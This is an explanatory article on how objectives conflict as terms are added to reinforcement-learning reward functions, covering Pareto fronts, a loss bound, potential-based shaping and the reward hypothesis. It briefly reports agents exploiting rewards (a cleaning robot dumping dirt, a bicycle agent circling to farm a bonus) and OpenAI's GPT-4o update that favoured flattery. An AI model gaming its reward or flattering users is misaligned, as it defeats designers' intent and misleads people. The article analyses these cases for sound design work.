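# How objectives come into conflict as terms are added to a reward function

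## Reward functions with several terms, and why they grow

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program by trial and error. The program, or agent, acts in an environment. It might control a simulated robot, play a game, or talk with a user. Its actions earn a numerical reward, and the training algorithm adjusts the agent so that actions with high reward become more likely. No one shows the agent the right action, so the reward has to express everything the designer wants.

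A policy is the rule, usually a neural network, by which the agent chooses its actions. Training runs in episodes, each a stretch of activity such as twenty seconds of walking. The return is the sum of the rewards over an episode, with later rewards usually discounted:

$$G = r_1 + \gamma r_2 + \gamma^2 r_3 + \dots$$

The discount factor, γ, is slightly below 1. At γ = 0.99 and fifty actions a second, both common settings for walking robots, a reward two seconds away counts for about 37% of its full value. Training searches for the policy with the highest average return but does not always find it. Some of the disagreement about conflicting objectives concerns the difference between that policy and the one training finds.

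Few tasks come down to a single quantity. A walking robot should keep to the commanded speed, but it should also stay upright, spare its motors and put its feet down softly. The usual practice is to write a formula for each of these and add them up:

$$R = w_1 r_1 + w_2 r_2 + \dots + w_n r_n$$

Each r is a term, each w is its weight, and R is the weighted sum. A term that adds to the total is a bonus, and one that subtracts from it is a penalty. The training algorithm receives only R, so a robot that loses 0.3 on its speed bonus and saves 0.3 on its motor penalty does exactly as well as before. The weights therefore work as exchange rates, often between things the designer never thought of trading.

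### What the designer wants and what the term measures

An objective is something the designer wants, such as safety or a clean floor. A term is a formula that a computer can evaluate while the agent runs. Russell and Norvig (1995) give an example in *Artificial Intelligence* of how much the two can differ. If the owner of a cleaning robot scores it by the amount of dirt it collects, a clever enough robot will carry in a load of dirt each morning, clean it up quickly and score well. The owner wanted a clean floor, but cleanliness is harder to measure than the weight of the dirt collected.

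The amount of dirt collected is a good measure of cleaning as long as the robot can't add dirt. If it can, the obvious fix is to penalize dropping dirt, but the reward function then has two terms, and the owner has to choose their relative weight. If the penalty is too heavy, the robot may stop going near the flowerpots, and the owner will want a third term.

In *Where the goblins came from*, OpenAI traced its models' odd habit of mentioning goblins to a reward signal used to train a "Nerdy" personality for ChatGPT. According to The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*, the signal was meant to flag good answers, but it happened to favor creature metaphors. The personality produced only 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of goblin mentions. OpenAI removed the signal from training and also filtered the data.

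### The revision loop

Designers mostly find such faults by watching a trained agent, then change the reward and train again. *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues, 2021) describes this routine for a water reservoir with a power plant. The engineer sets a large penalty for floods, a bonus for power output and a penalty for every time step in which farmers are short of water. The engineer then trains a policy, checks its behavior, and keeps revising the reward and retraining until the behavior is acceptable.

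*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), a benchmark study from the Anthropic Fellows Program, the University of Edinburgh and Anthropic, reduces reward design to a loop of four steps: propose a reward, train a policy, evaluate its behavior, and revise. Its running example is a robot arm that should lift a cube and hold it at a target height for two seconds. The reward is the sum of terms for reaching, lifting and holding. If the arm lifts the cube but immediately drops it, the feedback for the next round is to raise the reward for holding. A revision is one pass in which the designer adds or removes a term, or changes a weight, and then retrains the policy.

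Rewards grow under this routine because adding a term is easier than removing one. A fault in behavior is visible and can be named, so a term against it is usually simple to write. Removing a term is riskier because the fault it prevented may return, and the only way to find out is another training run. Some added terms do not concern the task. *OmniRetarget* (2025), a system that turns recorded human motion into training data for humanoid robots, attributes many of the extra terms in earlier work to flaws in the recordings, which designers tried to offset with terms on foot flight and contact time.

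The effect of revising a reward function is hard to foresee. Xie, Clary and colleagues (2019), who trained a two-legged robot to walk, wrote in *Iterative Reinforcement Learning Based Design of Dynamic Locomotion Skills for Cassie* that the iterative process is "inevitable in practice" and that the outcomes of reward changes are difficult to predict. Automation has not removed the difficulty. Eureka, a system in which a language model writes the reward code, generates several candidates per round and trains a policy on each. The 2026 benchmark study reproduces one round on a button-pressing task, in which the best of eight candidate rewards from the same model led to 89% success and the worst to 0%. The study describes manual reward design as laborious and error-prone even for experts, citing work by Serena Booth and colleagues on how experts design rewards.

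The loop also stops at the first acceptable policy, which may be far from the best. Hayes and colleagues point to two studies of a wet clutch, a transmission part that should engage both fast and smoothly. The earlier study used a single reward and got acceptable results. The later study tried several ways of combining the two objectives and found better policies.

### How large rewards get

In *SSR*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a humanoid robot to climb stairs, step onto platforms and cross gaps using a forward-facing depth camera. Their reward has 22 terms, of which 9 are bonuses and 13 are penalties. Half of the terms appear here.

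| Term | What it measures | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Linear velocity tracking | Closeness of horizontal speed to the command | +1.0 |
| Orientation | How level the body is | +0.5 |
| Base height | Closeness of body height to 0.68 m | +0.4 |
| Smoothness | Abrupt changes across three successive actions | −0.06 |
| Joint torque | Squared torque, as a share of each joint's maximum | −0.6 |
| Joint deviation | Distance of the joints from their default pose | −1.8 |
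| Joint torque limits | Share of joints above their maximum torque | −6.0 |
| Impact velocity | Squared vertical speed of a foot in contact with the ground | −1.3 |
| Feet air time | Time a foot stays off the ground beyond 0.4 s | −2.0 |
| Foothold guidance | Support under the current or predicted foothold | +1.0 |
| Motion style | Resemblance to recorded human motion | +1.0 |

Most rows correspond to ways a walking robot can go wrong, such as stamping, overloading a motor or standing on the edge of a stair. Foothold guidance and motion style are separate groups. A second layer of weights balances the groups, with 1.0 for the twenty locomotion terms together, 0.25 for footholds and 0.2 for style. Yu and colleagues apply these group weights to the advantage, which measures how much better an action scored than the average alternative and is used to update the policy.

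*ULC* (Sun, Feng and colleagues, 2025) uses 24 terms for a humanoid that walks and handles objects at the same time. Its reward table and that of Yu and colleagues both include a term for how long a foot stays in the air, but with opposite signs. Yu and colleagues penalize air time beyond 0.4 seconds, while *ULC* rewards air time up to 0.4 seconds. Presumably the first robot was taking overlong steps and the second was shuffling, or the designers feared they would. A term taken from another paper may therefore correct a fault that one's own robot does not have.

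Large reward tables are common but not universal. Seo, Sferrazza and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Sim-to-Real Humanoid Locomotion in 15 Minutes*, say that traditional humanoid rewards have 20 or more terms, which makes tuning difficult and training brittle. They got robust walking on rough ground with fewer than ten, adding a term only when they needed it. *HLO-AMP* (2026), on humanoids that move objects, lists 11 terms for its high-level policy, and *OmniRetarget* uses five because its motion data are clean enough to imitate directly. These counts aren't directly comparable because the tasks differ, but some of the terms in long tables probably reflect the designers' method more than the difficulty of walking.

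Chatbot developers also combine several reward terms, though theirs are less precisely defined. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) lists some of what the company considers when it chooses reward signals: whether answers are correct, helpful, safe and in line with its published behavior guidelines, and whether users like them. OpenAI says that the set of signals and their relative weighting shape the resulting behavior. An update to GPT-4o in April 2025, which the company began withdrawing within days, added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI came to believe that this and other changes, each of which had looked beneficial individually, together weakened the primary signal that had been limiting flattery.

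### Conflict, dominance and the Pareto front

To say precisely when objectives conflict, it helps to stop adding them up for a moment. Suppose a company trains a delivery robot and cares about speed and safety. Training under different rewards has produced four policies (the numbers are invented):

| Policy | Deliveries per hour | Collision-free trips per 100 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 80 |
| B | 8 | 95 |
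| C | 5 | 99 |
| D | 7 | 90 |

B is both faster and safer than D, so a company with these two objectives has no reason to run D. One policy dominates another when it is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one. Hayes and colleagues define this by expected returns. If Vᵢ(π) is the expected return of policy π on objective i, then π dominates another policy π′ when

$$V_i(\pi) \ge V_i(\pi') \ \text{ for every } i, \quad \text{and} \quad V_j(\pi) > V_j(\pi') \ \text{ for at least one } j$$

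The Pareto front is the set of policies that no other policy dominates, in this case A, B and C. The front usually has more than one member because, as *Divide and Conquer* (2024) notes, generally no single policy is best on every objective.

Objectives conflict when no available policy can improve one without worsening another. A company running B faces such a conflict. A company running D does not, since switching to B would improve both objectives, but its engineers may not know that. If they have only seen A and D, they will conclude that gaining ten safe trips per hundred means losing three deliveries an hour, when switching from A to B would gain fifteen safe trips and lose only two deliveries. A better sensor or a longer training run can also make available a policy that beats all four, which would show that the conflict came from the limits of the robot or its training rather than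 from the deliveries themselves.

When the two terms are summed again, with a weight of 1 on collision-free trips and w on deliveries, C has the highest total while w is below about 1.33, B from there up to 7.5, and A above 7.5. D never has the highest total. Raising w from 2 to 7 changes nothing, but raising it from 7 to 8 results in fifteen fewer collision-free trips per hundred. Hayes and colleagues warn that a power plant operator who wants twice the power cannot just double the weight on power, because the relation between weights and outcomes may well be non-linear.

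### Conflict and mere difference in scale

One term can also outweigh another because they are measured in different units. In the example, with equal weights and deliveries counted per hour, the winner is C, the safest policy. If deliveries are counted per ten-hour day instead, with the same weights, the winner is A, the most dangerous policy, even though the policies and the front haven't changed.

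The weights in a published table are a poor guide to what its designers care about, because the terms they multiply differ in scale and in how often they apply. In the reward of Sun and colleagues, the penalty for ending an episode early has a weight of 200 and the penalty on joint acceleration has a weight of 0.00000025, a ratio of 800 million. But the acceleration term sums the squares of the joint accelerations, so twenty joints accelerating at 100 radians per second squared give 200,000, and a penalty of 0.05. That penalty can recur at each of the thousand steps in a twenty-second episode, while the penalty for early termination applies once. Yu and colleagues divide many of their terms by the joint's maximum and by the number of joints, and partly for that reason their weights stay between 0.06 and 6. Only the ratios between weights affect which policy is best. In *SUN* (2026), where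 a language model tunes reward weights for robots, the reward is divided by the sum of the weights, so weights of 1 and 2 give the same reward as weights of 2 and 4.

Rescaling can fix a mismatch of units but not a conflict between objectives, because changing the weights only selects a different point on the Pareto front. Telling the two problems apart takes experiments. *Demystifying Reward Design in Reinforcement Learning for Upper Extremity Interaction* (2025) varied one weight at a time for a simulated human arm with a bonus for success and a penalty for effort. Effort weights of about 2 or more tended to lower the success rate, which looks like a trade-off. But lowering the weight did not reliably make the arm faster, and weights below 0.2 could leave it stuck in poor movements. At those low weights, a somewhat larger penalty may well have helped with both objectives, which would mean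 they were not in conflict there, even if they were at high weights.

Researchers and engineers deal with conflicting objectives in four main ways. Some keep a single weighted sum and tune the weights. Some turn the terms that must not be traded off into constraints that the policy has to satisfy. Others keep the objectives separate and map the trade-offs before anyone chooses among them, and others prefer to stop relying on hand-written terms. The choice depends largely on three disputed points: whether revising a reward improves it, whether the conflict comes from the objectives or the training method, and whether anyone can detect the conflict early.

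## What an added term does to the objectives already there

Suppose a designer has trained a robot with policy A, the best possible policy for the current reward. The robot's motors run hot, so the designer adds a term for motor heat with weight w and retrains, which produces policy B, the best possible policy for the revised reward. Comparing A and B under both rewards gives limits on how much lower B scores than A under the old reward.

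### The loss bound

Write V_old for a policy's expected return under the old reward, and V_new for its expected return on the new term alone, counted so that higher is better. Returns are sums, so a policy's return under the revised reward is V_old plus w times V_new. A is best for the old reward and B is best for the revised one:

$$V_{\text{old}}(A) \ge V_{\text{old}}(B)$$

$$V_{\text{old}}(B) + w\,V_{\text{new}}(B) \ge V_{\text{old}}(A) + w\,V_{\text{new}}(A)$$

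Rearranging the second line and joining it to the first gives

$$0 \le V_{\text{old}}(A) - V_{\text{old}}(B) \le w\,\big[V_{\text{new}}(B) - V_{\text{new}}(A)\big]$$

Suppose policy A is best under the old reward, and policy B is best after a new term is added with weight w. B cannot score higher than A on the old reward, and it scores lower by at most w times its gain on the new term. If the weight is 0.5 and B scores 5 points better than A on motor heat, B scores between 0 and 2.5 points lower on the old reward. If it scored more than 2.5 points lower, A would have the higher revised total.

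A designer can use the bound before training. For example, without discounting, a smoothness term that lies between 0 and 1 at each of 1,000 steps and has a weight of 0.01 can lower the old reward by at most 10 points an episode. If a perfect walk earns 1,000 points, that is a 1% loss, which most designers would accept. But twenty such terms could reduce the old reward by up to 20%, because the bound applies to the sum of the added terms.

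Adding a term takes nothing from the existing objectives when the policy that was best for them already does as well on the new term as any policy can. The lecture notes *Penalty Methods* (Venkatraman and Lakshmanan, 2013) describe a standard case from optimization theory, a penalty that is zero wherever a solution respects a limit and positive everywhere else. If the old best policy already respects the limit, it remains the best after the penalty is added, however large the penalty's weight. A penalty on energy is different because nearly every policy that does anything uses some energy and could use less.

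Changing a weight works the same way as adding a term. Raising the weight on smoothness from 0.6 to 0.8 is equivalent to adding a second smoothness term with a weight of 0.2, so it cannot make smoothness worse or the rest of the reward better. Removing a term cannot lower the remaining reward or raise the score on the removed term.

The bound applies to the old reward as a sum, so one old objective may rise while the sum falls, and another may fall by more than the sum does. The bound does not cover an objective that no term measures. It also assumes that training finds the best policy each time. If training can fall short by up to ε points, B may beat A on the old reward by up to ε, or lose by up to ε more than the bound allows. When a new penalty appears to improve everything at once, the earlier training run probably stopped short of what was possible. This may be what happened with the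 simulated arm that got stuck in poor movements when its effort penalty was very small.

### Four policies and three modest penalties

Suppose a team is training a robot to carry parcels and has only four policies to choose from. The numbers are invented, and higher is better in every column.

| Policy | Task | Energy saving | Smoothness | Low wear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P1 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| P2 | 8 | 5 | 1 | 1 |
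| P3 | 5 | 6 | 6 | 2 |
| P4 | 1 | 8 | 8 | 9 |

Policy P1 sprints, P2 runs more economically, P3 walks carefully, and P4 hardly moves. No policy dominates another, so all four are on the Pareto front.

The team starts by rewarding only the task, and P1 wins. The battery runs flat by noon, so they add energy saving with a weight of 0.5. The resulting robot is jerky, so they add smoothness with a weight of 0.6. Then a mechanic complains about worn joints, so they add low wear with a weight of 0.5. The totals after each revision are below, with the winner in bold.

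| Policy | Task only | Energy added at 0.5 | Smoothness added at 0.6 | Low wear added at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P1 | **10** | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| P2 | 8 | **10.5** | 11.1 | 11.6 |
| P3 | 5 | 8 | **11.6** | 12.6 |
| P4 | 1 | 5 | 9.8 | **14.3** |

After three revisions, each a response to a real complaint, the best policy is the robot that hardly moves. Every weight is smaller than the task's weight of 1, and the loss bound holds at every step:

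| Revision | Change of policy | Loss on the old reward | Most the bound allows | Loss on the task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Energy saving, 0.5 | P1 to P2 | 10 − 8 = 2 | 0.5 × 5 = 2.5 | 2 |
| Smoothness, 0.6 | P2 to P3 | 10.5 − 8 = 2.5 | 0.6 × 5 = 3 | 3 |
| Low wear, 0.5 | P3 to P4 | 11.6 − 9.8 = 1.8 | 0.5 × 7 = 3.5 | 4 |

The last revision has the smallest loss on the old reward and the largest loss on the task. The task falls from 5 to 1, but energy saving and smoothness each rise from 6 to 8, adding 1 and 1.2 points after weighting. The old reward therefore falls by only 1.8. The task's loss of 4 does not violate the bound of 3.5, because the bound applies to the whole old reward, which by now has three terms. The bound directly limits the task's loss only at the first revision, when the task is the entire reward.

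Over all three revisions, the bound is too loose to be useful. Treated as a single term, the additions give P4 13.3 points (4 for energy, 4.8 for smoothness and 4.5 for wear) and P1 none. By the bound, they could have reduced the task score by up to 13.3 points, which is more than the 10 points it could lose.

The penalties add up because they all favor inaction. A robot that stands still saves energy, makes no jerky movements and wears out no joints. Although the team added the three penalties to address separate concerns, with weights of 0.5, 0.6 and 0.5, together they favor standing still much as a single term with a weight of 1.6 would. Real reward tables contain many such terms. In the stair-climbing reward of Yu and colleagues, the penalties on abrupt actions, on the impact of the feet and on the time a foot spends in the air all vanish, or nearly vanish, for a robot standing in its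 default pose. The bonuses for following the commanded speed have to outweigh all the penalties together.

Testing each penalty separately would not have revealed the problem. P1 still wins by 10 to 8.6 when only smoothness is added, and by 10 to 8.5 when only low wear is added. But when both are added and energy is left out, P4 wins by 10.3 to 10.

The last term added is not necessarily the one to remove, because the best policy depends on which terms are in the reward and not on the order in which they were added. Low wear is the obvious term to remove, since the robot stopped working when the team added it. Removing it would bring back P3, with a task score of 5, but removing smoothness instead would bring back P2, with a task score of 8. Removing energy saving would leave P4 in place.

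### How the trouble grows with the number of terms

The task contributes a smaller share of the reward as terms are added. In the parcel example, the winning policy earns 100% of its total from the task at first, then 76%, 43% and 7%. The winning total rises from 10 to 10.5, 11.6 and 14.3, so each revision would seem like an improvement to anyone judging by total reward.

The task's share of the total reward matters because it indicates how much reward an agent can get while neglecting the task. The agent also learns from the total, so when most of the variation in the total comes from other terms, a slightly better way of doing the task is probably harder for the training algorithm to detect. Some methods of normalizing rewards make this worse. A small share does no harm by itself, since adding 100 points to every policy's total would cut the task's share to almost nothing without changing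 how the policies rank.

The number of possible conflicts grows faster than the number of terms. A reward with n terms has n(n−1)/2 pairs, which is 6 pairs for 4 terms, 231 for the 22 terms of Yu and colleagues, and 276 for the 24 terms of Sun and colleagues. A new term can conflict with any term already in the reward, so adding the second term creates one pair to check and adding the twenty-third creates 22. Checking a pair properly takes at least one training run, and usually several, because two terms can be compatible at some weights but not others. Few teams have the resources to run 231 of these checks for a single robot.

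Checking every pair of objectives would still miss some conflicts. Suppose a delivery robot's battery holds 10 units of energy per trip, and driving at full speed, keeping the cargo cold and running the collision sensors take 4 units each. The battery can power any two of these, so for each pair there is a policy that does perfectly on both objectives, but all three together need 12 units. This can happen wherever several objectives share a limited resource, such as time, motor torque or the length of an answer. With 22 terms there are 1,540 groups of three to check, and a conflict may involve four or five terms at once.

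When an objective suffers, designers usually raise its weight. For the parcel robot, suppose the team raises the task weight from 1 to 1.5. P2 then wins with 15.6 points, against 15.1 for P3, 15 for P1 and 14.8 for P4. The robot delivers parcels again, but smoothness has dropped from 8 to 1 and low wear from 9 to 1, so two of the old complaints come back. If the team then raises the weight on smoothness from 0.6 to 0.8, P4 wins by 16.4 to 16.3, and the robot stops moving again.

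A compromise is possible in this example, since P3 wins for any smoothness weight between 0.70 and 0.75 when the task weight is 1.5. But the team doesn't know where that range is. They see only one trained robot per attempt, and the robots on either side of the range fail in opposite ways. Much of the effort in automated reward design probably goes into this kind of search. The language models that *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* compares mostly write weighted sums, and their later revisions mainly adjust coefficients instead of changing the structure. The study finds diminishing returns from further rounds and suggests that this focus on coefficients is the likely reason.

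### Bonuses that an agent can collect repeatedly

The loss bound limits the loss in task reward to w times the gain on the new term, so it is useful only if that gain is limited. A smoothness score has a maximum at each step, and an episode has a finite number of steps. But some bonuses reward an event that the agent can repeat, and in a long enough episode the gain on such a bonus can exceed the maximum task reward.

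Designers originally add most of these bonuses as hints. An agent rewarded only for reaching a distant goal may act for a very long time before it earns anything, and until then it has no reward to learn from. Designers therefore add small rewards for progress toward the goal, a practice known as reward shaping.

In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) trained an agent to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a goal. Their first experiments rewarded the agent for driving toward the goal but did not punish it for driving away, and the agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 meters around the starting point. Klassen (2016) quotes their account in the lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, including their remark that the reward function was in fact rewarding this behavior. Roughly half of any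 circle heads toward a distant goal, so the agent collected the reward on that half, lost nothing on the other half, and could repeat the circle.

Klassen reduces the problem to a row of four positions with a goal at the end. Each move forward or back costs 1, and reaching the goal pays 100. Riding straight to the goal from the first position takes three moves and the final step, and earns 97. Adding a bonus of 3 for every move toward the goal raises this to 106. But a move forward now earns a net 2 and a move back still costs 1, so moving forward and back earns 1 point and leaves the bicycle where it was. The agent can repeat this any number of times before going on to the goal, so with no discounting and no time limit, its best strategy is never to reach the goal.

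Klassen's example has no discounting. With a discount factor of 0.99, rocking back and forth forever is worth about 51 points and the straight ride about 103, so the best policy goes to the goal. At 0.999, rocking is worth about 501 points and the straight ride about 106, so rocking is better. A bonus that caused no trouble in one project can therefore fail in another where the designer has only raised the discount factor.

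### Shaping that leaves the best policy unchanged

The obvious remedy for the bicycle is to charge the agent for riding away from the goal as much as it earns for riding toward it. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, turned this idea into a theorem. The designer picks a potential function, Φ, which assigns a number to every state of the environment. It may be any function, though a useful one is higher in more promising states. Each time the agent moves from state s to state s′, it receives an extra reward of

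$$F(s, s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

where γ is the discount factor used in training. Under the conditions discussed below, every policy that is best with the extra reward is also best without it, and the reverse holds too. Researchers call this potential-based shaping.

The proof comes down to cancellation along a path. Over three moves, from s₀ to s₃, the discounted extra rewards add up to

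$$\big[\gamma\Phi(s_1) - \Phi(s_0)\big] + \gamma\big[\gamma\Phi(s_2) - \Phi(s_1)\big] + \gamma^2\big[\gamma\Phi(s_3) - \Phi(s_2)\big] = \gamma^3\Phi(s_3) - \Phi(s_0)$$

The potential of s₁ appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, both multiplied by γ, and the same happens to s₂ with γ². Only the two ends remain. Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, writes the general result for a path of N moves, with U for the ordinary return and U_Φ for the return with shaping:

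$$U_\Phi = U + \gamma^N \Phi(s_N) - \Phi(s_0)$$

The agent does not control where it starts, so Φ(s₀) is the same for every policy and cannot affect the choice among them. If the final potential is zero, or if discounting shrinks it to zero over an endless run, shaping shifts every policy's expected return from a given start by the same amount. The theorem therefore also applies to nearly best policies, which, as Klassen notes, remain nearly best.

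*Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (Wiewiora, 2003) compares the potential to a landscape. An agent gains reward by climbing and loses it by descending, and a loop ends at the height where it began. Klassen gives the four positions of the bicycle example potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9. A move forward then gains an extra 3 points and a move back loses 3. These cancel, so moving forward and back still loses 2 points, as it did before anyone added a bonus.

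#### The conditions

Designers are most likely to violate the theorem's conditions at the end of an episode. Grześ gives an example with two possible endings. The first has a reward of 0 and a potential of 1,000, and the second has a reward of 100 and a potential of 10. From a state with a potential of 0, the agent should choose the second. With shaping and a discount factor of 0.99, it receives 990 for the first ending and 109.9 for the second, so it chooses the first. It makes the same mistake with any discount factor above 10/99, or about 0.1, which includes practically every value in use.

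Grześ shows that dropping the extra reward on the last move is not enough, because the states just before the two endings can differ in potential in the same way. He instead sets the potential to zero wherever an episode stops. The extra reward on the last move is then −Φ for the state the agent is leaving, which cancels the extra reward the agent had built up. This applies to every stopping point, including a time limit. A walking robot's episode may end in a fall or after twenty seconds in almost any pose, and its final pose is given zero potential for that episode. Klassen's bicycle does not need the correction because it has only one place to finish.

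The extra reward must also use the same discount factor as training, or the intermediate potentials do not cancel. Φ can depend only on the state, so a bonus for a particular action, such as pushing off with the left foot, does not fit the formula as Ng and colleagues stated it.

Ng and colleagues also proved a converse. Apart from multiplying the whole reward by a positive constant, any other change may lead to a worse policy unless the designer knows more about the environment. A designer who does know more may be able to use an ordinary bonus, but has to justify it separately for each environment. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) extends the result and characterizes all the reward changes that preserve the best policies.

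Potential-based shaping does not guarantee faster learning. Wiewiora proved that, for a common family of algorithms, it has exactly the same effect as changing the agent's initial Q-values, which are its estimates of the future reward from each action in each state. Given the same experience, an agent that starts with the potential Φ added to its Q-values and receives no shaping makes the same updates as an agent that receives the shaping. The two also choose actions with the same probabilities under almost all the usual rules for choosing actions. Good initial Q-values help a great deal, but if they start below the true values, the time needed to find a goal for the first time can grow exponentially with the number of states and actions. A poor potential can therefore make the best policy much harder to find, even though it doesn't change which policy is best.

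The ideal potential for each state is the best return achievable from it. A designer who already knew those returns would have little need to train an agent, so in practice designers estimate them. Klassen describes a grid in which every move gives a reward of -1 and succeeds 80% of the time, so a reasonable potential is minus the number of squares left to the goal, divided by 0.8. Nobody has such a formula for a humanoid carrying a box up stairs. Devidze (2024), in *Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, says that finding a suitable potential takes deep knowledge of the domain, and that the resulting rewards are hard for people to interpret because they attach a number to everything the agent might do. Hand-written bonuses for subgoals are easier to read, which may be one reason designers still use them, even though Devidze finds that they often change which policy is best.

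#### Hints and objectives

The theorem applies only to terms that help an agent learn, not to those that express something the designer wants. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* compares two versions of a tracking reward for a robot. The direct version rewards the current value of Φ at every step, so a robot that tracks its target well keeps receiving reward. The potential-based version rewards only improvement in Φ. If the designer wants accurate tracking and no other term rewards it, the potential-based version is useless because it doesn't change the best policy.

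The same reasoning applies when the designer keeps the objectives separate instead of adding them up. *Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations for Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Mannion, Devlin and Mason, 2017) studies shaping for agents that receive a separate reward for each objective. If potential-based shaping shifts each objective's return by an amount that is the same for every policy, it doesn't change which policies dominate which, so the Pareto front keeps the same members. Such shaping can neither create nor resolve a conflict between objectives.

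An energy penalty illustrates the difference. Battery charge is part of the robot's state, so a designer could use it as the potential. Without discounting, the robot then loses a point for every unit of charge it uses, as it would under an ordinary energy penalty. But if the potential is zero at the end of the episode, as Grześ requires, the last step deducts whatever charge is left. Every policy then gets the same total from the term, so the robot gains nothing from it by saving charge, and the parcel robot would go back to sprinting as P1. If the designer leaves out the final correction, the term does save energy, but it is then a real objective again, and the old reward can lose up to w times what the term gains.

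## The case for one weighted sum, tuned with care

The parcel robot stopped moving under a weighted sum, but a defender of weighted sums would blame the choice of weights. P2, which scored 8 on the task, was available throughout, and it would have had the highest weighted sum under many other choices of weights.

The first argument for a weighted sum is that it makes explicit a trade-off the agent has to make anyway. A delivery robot at a crossing either slows down or doesn't, and its behavior over thousands of crossings implies how much speed it gives up for safety, even if nobody chose that rate. A weighted sum states the rate as a number. If the penalty for a collision equals the reward for 40 deliveries, anyone on the team can see the figure and argue about it.

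Other approaches also require someone to decide how to trade one objective against another. A company that trains several robots with different balances of speed and safety must still pick one to send out, and a company that caps the collision rate must choose the cap. Defenders of the weighted sum would rather make the trade-off openly in the weights and put their effort into setting them well.

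### The reward hypothesis

The most general version of this position is the reward hypothesis, which Richard Sutton put forward in 2004. It holds that any goal or purpose can be understood as maximizing the expected sum of a single numerical reward. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan, 2024) lists it among three dogmas that have shaped the field.

Silver, Singh, Precup and Sutton claimed in *Reward is Enough* (2021) that intelligence and its abilities can be understood as serving the maximization of reward. Their example is an agent that earns one point for every round pebble it collects. To collect as many as possible, it might have to learn how tides move pebbles, persuade people to help, and eventually build a pebble-collecting corporation. They acknowledged that an agent can have several objectives but held that a single reward can represent a weighted combination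 of them. They also argued that a method built for a special case, such as multi-objective learning, usually doesn't carry over to other problems, and that a solution to the general problem also solves the special cases.

*Scalar reward is not enough* (Vamplew, Smith and colleagues, 2021) reverses that last argument. A single reward is a list of rewards with one entry, so methods that handle several rewards also handle one, but methods that handle one don't necessarily handle several.

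Vamplew and colleagues also argue from biology that no single reward could combine an animal's drives. An animal in pain has to respond at once, while a hungry one can wait for hours or days, and food is worth more to it the hungrier it gets. Their conclusion doesn't follow, because weights that vary with context can become part of the state. *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025) accepts this, even though it is critical of the reward hypothesis. The parcel robot's designer, for example, could keep the weight on the energy term fixed and write the term so that it counts each unit of charge double when the battery is nearly empty.

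Vamplew and colleagues compare the pebble collector to the paperclip maximizer, a thought experiment in which a superintelligent AI told to make paperclips enslaves humanity and uses up every available resource. The comparison is fair, but the pebble reward has only one term, and the danger comes from everything that term leaves out. A designer who adds terms for the missing objectives is building a weighted sum. The designer may well overlook some objectives, but keeping the rewards separate wouldn't help with that.

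Their practical objections are stronger. An agent trained only on a sum doesn't estimate how well it will do on each objective, so someone has to retrain it when priorities change. An agent that learns about each objective separately can switch to a new balance almost at once. Separate objectives also make bad decisions easier to explain, although logging every term of a weighted sum provides part of this benefit. And some good compromises can't be reached with any choice of weights. But the scheme that Vamplew and colleagues propose ends by selecting one policy from a set, according to some measure of overall utility. It usefully postpones the choice of an exchange rate until the options are known, but someone still has to make that choice.

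### When a single number is enough

The dispute over which method is more general depends on whether one number can represent what a designer wants. In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022) worked out exactly when it can. They treat a goal as a set of preferences between histories (records of what an agent observed and did) and between gambles over histories. On their reading of the hypothesis, a reward that depends only on the latest experience can represent these preferences if and only if they meet five conditions. The first four come from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's theory of rational choice.

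| Condition | What it requires | A preference that breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | Of any two options, the designer prefers one or is indifferent | Having no view on how justice compares with mercy |
| Transitivity | Anyone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C | A committee that votes for A over B, B over C, and C over A |
| Independence | Mixing two options with the same third option, at the same odds, doesn't change which is better | A limit on the average number of collisions |
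| Continuity | If A is better than B and B is better than C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B | Refusing any risk of a fatal accident, whatever the gain |
| Temporal γ-indifference | Putting the same event before two futures scales the strength of the preference between them by a discount factor that depends only on the event | Wanting a robot to keep left everywhere or keep right everywhere, but never to switch |

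Having several objectives breaks none of these conditions by itself. In fact, a theorem by the economist John Harsanyi, which Pitis (2023), in *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards*, applies to artificial agents, is probably the best formal argument for weighted sums. Suppose that the preferences for each objective meet the first four conditions, and so do the designer's overall preferences. Suppose also that two options which are equally good on every objective are equally good overall. Then the overall value of a policy must be

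$$V(\pi) = c + w_1 V_1(\pi) + w_2 V_2(\pi) + \dots + w_n V_n(\pi)$$

with the same weights in every situation. The theorem doesn't say what the weights are, and without a further assumption they need not even be positive.

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, proved a related result for reinforcement learning. If any single Markovian reward ranks all policies as the designer would, then some weighted sum of the objectives' rewards does too. So a designer who wants a single reward gains nothing from a more elaborate formula. But the result also means that a single reward can't express some other sensible ways to rank policies, such as judging each policy by its worst objective or counting how many objectives reach a target.

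Ranking every policy correctly is a demanding standard. If only the best policy mattered, a designer could make almost any fixed policy the best by giving a reward of one point whenever the agent does what that policy would do, but the designer would need to have the policy already. Skalse and Abate also point out that training usually can't find the best policy in a complex environment, so the reward has to rank the others sensibly too.

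#### Limits and absolute priorities

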